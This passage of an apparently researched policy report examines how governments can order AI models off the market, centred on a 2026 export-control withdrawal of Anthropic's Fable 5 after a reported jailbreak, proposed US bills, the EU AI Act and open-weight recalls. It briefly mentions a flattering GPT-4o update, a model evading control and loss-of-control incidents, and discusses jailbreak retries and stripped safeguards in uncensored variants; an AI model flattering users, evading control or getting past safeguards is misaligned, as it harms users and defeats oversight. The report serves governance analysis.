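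The Harvard Law Review essay responds to both points. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a program's machine-readable version, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version, so the mere possibility of copying a model shouldn't turn access into a release. And the letter named the two models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", but he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter. The essay came later and considers the letter's text, which makes its doubts more persuasive.

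No court had settled the question before the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later.

Export law also gave the order an awkward scope. The order affected Americans, whom export controls aren't meant to restrict. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that customers in allied countries lost access "without warning and without any contractual remedy". The order covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's report was about the safeguards on Fable 5, but it didn't cover the other models that could reproduce Amazon's results. An administration official told Axios that those models fell below the bar that Mythos had set. That distinction is reasonable if the government feared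 the worst Mythos could do, but a poor one if its concern was Amazon's findings.

The withdrawal also affected rivals. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after the administration asked it to.

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the withdrawal order. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. Neither side can prove its view of the motive, but a published standard would have made it easier to dismiss the suspicion that the dispute motivated the order. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models and explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement.

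### The terms of return

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted it from the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove says the list covers over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5 but stayed offline because anyone could sign up for it. Officials were relying on limits on who could use the model, which are easier to check than the quality of a filter.

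Four days later he lifted the remaining controls in exchange for three commitments, according to DW. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own account, the company promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

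Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. An attacker can still try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 70 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice 70 attempts from the same account. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter would block others.

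The new filter interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. When it does, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. By Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. The filter may therefore do little to hinder attackers while making Fable 5 less useful to programmers. This makes sense if the finding was harmless and the filter was mainly a way to end the dispute, but if the finding was dangerous, the government accepted a weak remedy.

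Anthropic had the technical ability to reverse the withdrawal completely. It could not have imposed such a withdrawal on an open-weight model. However, the reversal is legally conditional. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

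The settlement can't establish which side was right about the jailbreak, because Anthropic had good reasons to accept the terms even if it thought the order baseless. The company was preparing to list its shares, and Bove notes that open hostility with the government, or the risk of another shutdown, could have hindered the listing. By September, Lutnick was saying of the company, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that other developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary reviews.

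### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Much of the argument in June was about whether the jailbreak was serious, and the two sides had no agreed way to decide. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with feedback from Glasswing partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
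| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

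Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that does so today scores zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

Amazon's finding would probably score zero too. If every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that produces this result. The scale puts capability gain first, so it builds in the incremental-risk test that Anthropic relied on in its defence. The government could accept every score and still argue that it should act on capability alone.

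Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak could be rated critical in June and score zero in September without anyone fixing it, if a rival had since released a model that does the same things without a jailbreak. This is sensible for a decision about one model, since withdrawing it would no longer achieve much. But attackers would be better equipped than in June, and neither developer's jailbreak would register as a problem. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

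It also matters who scores a jailbreak's severity. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside testers say AI companies listen to their reports but dispute the severity of the findings and set their own timetable for fixes. A common scale won't change this if each developer grades its own jailbreaks. Officials, by contrast, are biased toward overrating severity, because they would share the blame for an attack but don't lose revenue when a model goes offline.

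In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, based on the one that security teams use for software vulnerabilities. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A government can't shut down a model for every jailbreak, so a single rule for every flaw, like Project Zero's disclosure deadline, wouldn't work here.

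## Legal powers to order an AI model off the market

No US recall statute covers general-purpose AI models, so the Commerce Department turned to export law when it wanted Fable 5 offline. Decades ago, Congress gave agencies recall powers over cars, medical devices and consumer goods. These recall laws differ most in whether the maker gets a hearing before or after it must stop selling.

### How US agencies order recalls

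| | Cars (NHTSA) | Medical devices (FDA) | Consumer goods (Consumer Product Safety Commission, CPSC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety defect, or a breach of a federal safety standard | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | A "substantial product hazard" |
| Hearing | Before the order | After an order to stop distribution, but before a recall order | Before the order, in a trial-like proceeding |
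| Who must prove the case | The government, in court if the maker refuses | The agency, which makes the finding itself | The agency's staff, before an administrative law judge |
| Remedy | Free repair, replacement or refund | Stop distribution and use, then recall | Repair, replacement or refund |
| Penalty for violations | Civil fines, capped at over $100 million for a related series | Fines, seizure, injunctions, criminal charges | Civil fines, capped at about $17 million for a related series, and criminal charges |

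NHTSA makes an initial decision that a defect exists and lets the maker and the public respond. It can then order a recall, but if the maker refuses, the government has to prove the defect to a judge. In 1983 the government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars whose rear brakes could lock, and it lost in 1987.

The FDA can order a maker to stop distributing a medical device, and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it, without holding a hearing first. It then offers an informal hearing within ten days, and can turn the order into a recall only after that. It can't recall a device from hospitals if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it there, unless the hospitals can immediately get an equivalent. A law on AI models could usefully borrow that rule, because some customers will have built a model into work that can't safely stop.

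The CPSC normally needs the full hearing first, although it can ask a federal court to act against an imminent hazard. It can also pressure a company more quickly by warning the public. In April 2021, after a child's death, it warned parents to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. Peloton called the warning misleading but recalled the machine less than three weeks later.

All three agencies usually press makers to recall products and seldom issue formal orders, but the power to issue them can still influence makers. Suppose a recall would cost a maker $100 million. Refusing would cost $10 million in legal fees, plus $180 million if it lost, including penalties and worse publicity. If the maker has a 60% chance of losing, refusing costs $118 million on average, so it recalls the product voluntarily. If the chance is 40%, refusing costs $82 million on average, so it fights. Stronger evidence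 from the agency raises the maker's chance of losing, so it can lead to a recall even if the case never reaches a judge.

This bargaining fails if the maker earns enough while it fights. In the earlier invented example, the developer earned $20 million for each day its flagship AI model stayed online. It would earn $3.6 billion during a six-month hearing, so it would litigate even a case it was certain to lose. For a lucrative hosted model, the FDA's sequence of stopping first and arguing within days makes much more sense than the CPSC's.

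### The European Union's power over models

The EU AI Act lets a regulator take a general-purpose model off the market, but its terms differ from those used in this report. Under the Act, a *withdrawal* keeps an AI system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A *recall* gets the system back from the organisations using it, takes it out of service or disables it. Switching off a hosted chatbot for everyone, which this report has so far called a withdrawal, is therefore closer to an EU recall. Both definitions refer to AI *systems*, meaning finished products, but Article 93 applies the same terms to the *models* inside them without defining what recalling a model involves.

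The European Commission, the EU's executive, has several steps available before it gets that far:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information under Article 91.
2. If the answers aren't enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can demand access through an API or to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by raising an alert.
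3. It can open a "structured dialogue". If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
4. Under Article 93 it can request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The request is backed by a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is only 75 days of the $20 million a day that the flagship model brings in. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or raise it.

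Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall contains no such test, and the Commission need only find the measure "necessary and appropriate". EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably still expect strong evidence for the harsher step, but the Act leaves that to the court.

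Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers, including Article 93, on 2 August 2026. The postponement that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 concerned high-risk systems, not these powers. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet used Article 93 to take a model off the market. Little can be concluded from this, because the earlier steps could easily take longer than the four months the Commission has had these powers.

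### The emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act

Shortly before the US government used export law against his company, Amodei wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that presents unacceptable risks. He set conditions on that power in the same June 2026 essay, which Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* quotes. Officials would have to take account of a third party's assessment, and the power would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The power would also have to come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

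Six weeks after the Fable 5 order, members of both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which included a power to order AI models off the market. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. Its lead Democratic sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, has since revised it, so the terms Congress considers may differ, but the July text answers most of the questions that the Fable 5 order left open.

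The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed types, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence, before any technical assessment. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this by explaining in writing why there was no time.

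| Day | What happens at the latest, if the developer contests the order |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | The Secretary notifies Congress |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary rules, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless he has issued a final one |
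| 135 | The final order lapses unless he renews it on a new finding |

A developer could ask a federal court in Washington to review a final order, but the court could review a provisional order only if the developer raised a constitutional claim. The court could set an order aside only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, which is a hard standard to meet.

The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under the July bill, the Secretary could have issued and lifted it without a judge considering whether the evidence was good enough. Anthropic would have been better off in other ways, because the Secretary would have had to state the basis for the order, the conditions for lifting it and any fix that would remove the danger. He would also have had to respond within 14 days to a request to lift the order.

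Amazon's finding probably wouldn't have met the test, since a few minor vulnerabilities fall far short of a billion dollars in damage. The bill's wording is unclear on Anthropic's main defence, that other public models could do the same. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But its exception for information that people can find elsewhere does not apply if the other source is a general-purpose AI model. A court would have to decide whether a rival's chatbot makes dangerous help publicly available, which is also the question that separates the incremental-risk test from the capability-based one.

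The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Whether that would prevent another improvised order like June's depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military intelligence services getting hold of the models. A future Secretary who gave that reason, and never claimed that a catastrophe was imminent, could argue that the restriction on his powers didn't apply.

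### A judge instead of the Secretary

In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press. It used a similar threshold of harm, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). But the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

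Under that draft, the court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model online. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

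Hashim attributes the draft to a company that had been the target of "a capricious executive branch" and wanted to protect itself. That seems right, but the company's motive doesn't make involving a judge a bad idea. That depends on how much harm waiting for the judge would do compared with a mistaken order.

Suppose a model is worth $30 million a day to its users and developer. Its expected harm is $50 million a day if officials are right about a danger, and $10 million a day if they have exaggerated it. If they are right, waiting ten days for a judge costs a net $200 million. If they are wrong, an immediate order wastes $20 million a day, or $900 million over 45 days. Assuming the judge always gets it right, waiting is better if more than about 18% of orders would be mistaken. But if the immediate order expired after ten days unless a judge approved it, a mistake would cost only $200 million,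 and acting first would be better unless more than half the orders were mistaken.

All of these figures are invented, but they illustrate how a very short order from the Secretary, followed by quick court approval, can provide most of the benefit of both the Secretary's speed and the court's care. Neither the July bill nor Anthropic's draft worked that way.

### The three bills of late 2026

By early December, Congress had three substantial proposals in front of it. None is law. Besides Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, there was the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The third was a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

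| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve the model first | The model must meet standards the government sets |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
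| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Republican sponsor | None formally | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act is the toughest proposal. Its sponsors promise civil penalties, due process and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers (office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is timing. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

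For a year and a half, the Secretary would be able to halt models without the standards, or much of the testing, meant to identify which ones are dangerous. Officials were in roughly the same position on 12 June.

MONITOR's main power is to refuse approval, which stops a model before anyone depends on it. This is much less disruptive than a recall, but some defects appear only after release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5 before launch and worked with it to reduce risks. Amazon still reported a bypass two days after the model came out. Millions of users will try things that no evaluator thought of, so a licensing system would need a recall power as well.

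### The case for a recall power, and its limits

The main argument for letting someone other than the developer decide is that a developer can profit from delaying a withdrawal while other people bear the harm. An order could also cover every similar model at once, so that no developer would lose customers to a rival whose model has the same defect, although the June order covered only Anthropic's models.

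Recall records can't separate stalling from slow diagnosis, which weakens the evidence that firms stall. A recall power would also add little in cases like the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI reversed within days without an order. It would matter for defects that are profitable, hidden or both. The best AI example is GG, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored and then kept for months. The July FRONTIER Act could not have been used against GG, because the harm came to individuals over weeks of conversation, not in a single incident with more than 50 victims.

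Car law doesn't have that gap because it has no single-incident threshold. The compensation fund for General Motors' faulty ignition switches accepted claims for 124 deaths, which happened in many separate crashes. With such a threshold, the regulator couldn't have ordered a recall of the cars.

Some groups want binding rules because the public can't see what companies know. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media told Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". In its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and no override of strong state laws. Hidden incidents are a good argument for audits and reporting duties, but they support a recall power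 only indirectly, because officials need to know about a defect before they can order a recall.

### Objections to the power

Officials will often have to act on poor evidence, as they did in June, and an order can do serious damage before anyone establishes the facts. Short orders that expire automatically limit that damage but don't eliminate it, because a customer who switches to another model in the first week may never come back.

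Political misuse is harder to guard against. The July bill would let the Secretary both issue the order and decide the developer's appeal within the department, possibly through a hearing officer he picks. He would also appoint the Under Secretary who advises him. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary on the bill, points out that this official would need no Senate confirmation and have no fixed term. An administration that wanted to punish a company could exploit these arrangements, particularly if a judge reviewed the order several weeks later and only for arbitrariness.

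Even if a statute were rejected, the government would still have power. It used export law in June, and by October it was running what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. The framework for that system was unpublished, and outsiders couldn't tell exactly which models it covered. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may do better by cooperating than by suing. If they usually cooperate, the right to appeal will rarely protect anyone. A published trigger for an order and stated conditions for lifting it will matter more, because a company can hold officials to them during a negotiation.

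The third objection is that developers will tell the government less if a report can lead to an order to withdraw a model. This follows from Cho and colleagues' theory of cover-ups. The same risk could also make developers less willing to let outsiders test their systems, since the June order began with another company's research.

*Congress moves at tech pace* recommends learning from aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss almost always escape discipline. That would help with employees and minor incidents, but less with a developer's most valuable model. Immunity removes the fine, but the developer still loses $20 million a day if its report leads to a withdrawal. A better incentive might be to promise developers that if they report a defect early, they can try a patch or a restriction first, unless the danger is immediate. Keeping investigations confidential, as Cho and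 colleagues recommend for the most harmful defects, would also help.

### What a statute has to settle

A law that allows a model to be ordered off the market must first define the danger that justifies doing so, and vague terms can take years to settle. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposed federal framework, notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident four years later. A numerical threshold like 50 deaths avoids some of this vagueness, but somebody still has to predict whether a model will cause that many. A sensible law could set a high threshold for emergency withdrawal and a lower one for ordering a patch after a hearing. The lower threshold would cover harm that builds up over many small cases.

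An agency also needs staff who can judge the evidence. The same institute discusses a system in which government experts must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer may launch if the experts miss a deadline. The review therefore depends on the agency's capacity to finish on time. The July FRONTIER Act had a similar weakness. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the new office appeared in a single line of the definitions. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill gave the office no money and no power to subpoena documents. Independent verifiers would have had to refer dangers to the government within 72 hours, but only for about five of the largest companies. No one would have had to pass on smaller developers' incident reports, and the Secretary would not have been required to act on a referral.

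To deter a developer from disobeying an order, penalties have to exceed the profit from disobeying. The July bill set civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation and counted each day as a separate violation. That maximum is half of what the hypothetical flagship developer earns each day by keeping its model online. The bill's criminal penalties, up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, would probably be a stronger deterrent. A fine tied to the model's daily revenue would be simpler.

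An order also has to specify which models it covers. Under the July bill, an order would have covered modified versions of a model by default, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Without such coverage, a developer could retrain the model slightly and release it under another name. But a modified version may fix the problem that prompted the order, so the law also needs a quick way to approve one. It is a separate question whether an order can bind people who have already downloaded the model.

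The last choice is what officials can order short of a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House proposal, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed orders limited to particular users, uses or channels of access. A fuller ladder might look like this:

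| Order | Suits a case in which | What officials should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Patch by a deadline | The defect is known and someone can test the fix | The defect exists and causes real harm |
| Rollback | The defect arrived with an update, and the earlier version lacks it | The earlier version is safer overall |
| Restriction | The danger comes from certain users, tools or uses | Limiting them would remove most of the danger |
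| Temporary withdrawal | Serious harm may be close and nothing narrower would work in time | A credible preliminary case, which they must prove within days |
| Withdrawal until further approval | Testing has confirmed the danger and attempted repairs have failed | Strong evidence, reviewed by a judge and renewed at fixed intervals |

Officials shouldn't have to try milder measures before ordering a temporary withdrawal. If a model is helping someone make a nerve agent right now, a deadline for a patch is no use, and officials should start with withdrawal. They should then have to ease the order as the evidence allows. The July bill would have required this by making the Secretary lift any part of an order that was no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophe. It would not have required him to consider a narrower order on the first day, when a restriction might have left most of the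 model's users unaffected.

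## Whether a recall can reach open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have no equivalent of the registration records that let carmakers write to the owners of recalled cars. Some developers ask for a name and email address before a download, but those records become incomplete as soon as someone passes on a copy.

The developer also loses the control it would have over a hosted model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, retrain it for another purpose or build it into an agent, and share the result without the developer knowing. Products built on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and the developer can't guarantee that users will adopt a fix, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

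Copies of open-weight models multiply quickly. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts model versions that answer requests the originals refuse. Other people had repackaged each version an average of 2.4 times in compressed formats, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. One account, huihui-ai, had published 192 uncensored models, which others had turned into roughly 1,800 compressed copies, about nine each.

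These copies sit in different accounts and on different sites. If a takedown has a 90% chance of finding any given copy, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three copies survives, and a 65% chance that at least one of ten does. One surviving copy is enough to keep the model available, because people can copy it again. The study's figures count copies in circulation, not copies left after a takedown, so real survival rates could be higher or lower than in this example.

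A site can find exact duplicates by comparing files, but retraining or compressing a model changes its files. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes two techniques that could help identify modified copies. Investigators can sometimes infer from a variant's weights which model it came from. A developer can also watermark the weights before release so that modified copies stay recognisable, but neither technique finds a copy on a private laptop.

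A court order to destroy copies of an open-weight model would have the same problem as a recall, because courts could enforce it only against people they can identify. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that some models have memorised some books, and notes that courts might order the destruction of a model that infringes copyright.

### Where an order could still work

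The largest open-weight models are too big for most people to run themselves. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at half a byte per weight, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most people who use such a model therefore probably go through a hosting company, which officials can find.

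Hosting open models is already a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. No good figure exists for how much use happens on private machines, so the last column below is a rough judgement.

| Who receives the order | What it can stop | Share of use it might reach |
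|---|---|---|
| The developer, for its own download page | New downloads from the original source | Almost none of the existing use |
| Repositories such as Hugging Face and Ollama | New downloads of the model and of any variants they can identify | Little existing use, but much of the future growth |
| Cloud hosts that sell access to the model | All use through those hosts, within hours | Probably most use of the largest models, and much less of small ones |
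| App stores | New installations of apps built on the model | A small share, since existing users keep their apps |
| Companies that run the model in their own products | Use by their staff and customers | Possibly a large share, but each company has to act |

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that developers build applications mainly after a compressed version or an Ollama listing appears, and respond less to uploads of the full weights. The study attributes the models' persistence to this repackaging. Officials could therefore slow new applications by having the repackaged versions removed from two repositories, even if the full weights stayed available elsewhere. But a US order wouldn't bind a Chinese repository such as ModelScope.

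Cloud companies also rent out empty servers and may not know which models their customers load onto them. An order to hosts is therefore much more likely to reach ordinary users than to reach people trying to avoid it.

In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app from app stores in South Korea over privacy concerns raised by the country's regulator, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and DeepSeek's website still worked. The suspension did not reach the model's weights, and did not need to, because the complaint was about how the service handled personal data.

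Companies that run a model themselves are easier to identify than private users, and they have contracts and reputations to protect. But installing a corrected version can be a lot of work for them. A hospital that has retrained the model on its own records, for example, would have to repeat the training and testing. Car owners leave many free recall repairs undone, even though those repairs don't require them to rebuild anything.

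Suppose an open-weight model has 1,000 users: 600 who use it through hosting services, 300 companies that run it on their own servers, and 100 individuals with private copies. A recall order that reaches 95% of the hosted users, 60% of the companies and 10% of the individuals reaches 760 users in total. This is a fairly successful recall if the defect is that the model misstates medicine doses, because users want correct doses and many of the other 240 will update once they hear of the problem. But if the defect is that the model helps people write malware, the few users who want malware will be among the 240 who keep using it.

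### Two removals at the source

In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted the Hugging Face repository from which it had distributed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Software that fetched the model from there stopped working until its developers changed the address. Other people posted a copy on the same site, so the model remained easy to find.

Runway gave no public reason, so it's unclear whether this was a recall. The model did have a known problem with its training data, which came from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. It recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless the models had additional safeguards.

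Runway's deletion is good evidence that a developer can't withdraw a popular model alone. But Hugging Face could have removed the mirror as well, so the case shows little about what an order to repositories could do.

LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it that December. The following August it published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. Anyone who held the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the removed links from their copy. But deleting a link does not change a model that has already learned from the image. To remove that influence from Stable Diffusion 1.5, someone would have had to retrain it, and even then every existing copy would still have been the old model.

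### A defect outside the weights

Hosts can repair some defects in open-weight models without the developer's help. On 27 August 2026 the internet company Cloudflare began offering GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on its Workers AI service. Over the next two weeks, 155 answers included material from other customers' requests.

Nothing was wrong with the model itself. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration error that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source software that ran the model. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) explains how this happened:

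1. Cloudflare set the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the machines that process prompts had room for only 681,280.
2. Cloudflare knew of the mismatch and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang did mark them as rejected, but replaced each one with a one-token placeholder and let the request continue.
3. The first group of machines wrote one page of memory for the placeholder. The second group, which writes the answers, read every page reserved for the original prompt.
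4. The unused pages still held other customers' data, and some of it ended up in the answer.

Cloudflare had tested for error codes and speed but had not checked whether the answers were correct. Security researcher Gadi Evron reported the leak late on 8 September. The next day Cloudflare reproduced it within 25 minutes, took the model offline at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40 after fixing the configuration and software, according to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026).

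The withdrawal lasted less than six hours and was followed by a patch that did not change the weights. It came less than a day after Evron's report, but 65 days after another user first reported the SGLang bug on 6 July. That user had described it as a fault that produced gibberish, and nobody had recognised it as a leak.

Customers learned little at the time. Cloudflare's status page mentioned only "increased errors" on 9 September, and the company published its full account almost seven weeks later, on the same day that SGLang's developers published theirs.

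Cloudflare's repair protected only its own customers. Anyone else who ran SGLang and split work between machines in the same way had to install an update, and the developers did not add the fixes to older branches. A recall order for GLM-5.3 would have covered the wrong product, since people using other models could have been running the same faulty software, while anyone running GLM-5.3 on a single server was safe.

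If a defect is in the weights, a host can only work around it or stop offering the model, unless someone publishes a corrected version.

### Is it pointless to recall a hosted model?

If an open-weight model can do the same things, withdrawing a hosted one may only inconvenience its law-abiding users. Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 order support this argument, at least for the finding that prompted the order. Kimi K2.7, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, was one of the models that matched Fable 5's results. The government could have ordered American companies to withdraw the closed models that also matched them, but it couldn't have recalled every copy of K2.7, so the order couldn't have kept that particular result from attackers.

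But one matching result doesn't make two models equally dangerous. K2.7 might fail at harder attacks that Fable 5 could manage without its safeguards. An attacker who uses an open model also needs suitable hardware or a host that won't notice the abuse, and some attackers will have neither.

The argument also applies only to abilities that some users want to misuse. If a hosted model gives wrong medicine doses, nobody will look for an open model that makes the same mistake, so fixing the hosted one still helps.

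The same reasoning, taken too far, could justify almost any release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about the practical skills and troubleshooting behind biological risks, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open models did about as well. One more release looks harmless compared with those models, but twelve releases that each raise the risk by 2% would together raise it by 27%. Evaluators could guard against this buildup by also comparing each new model with the models people could download a year earlier.

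### What a few months' delay is worth

A recall can keep a dangerous ability scarce until an open model catches up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long that takes by comparing an open model's score on an index that combines several tests with the scores of closed models, and finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
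|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

As of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, 93 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models about four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

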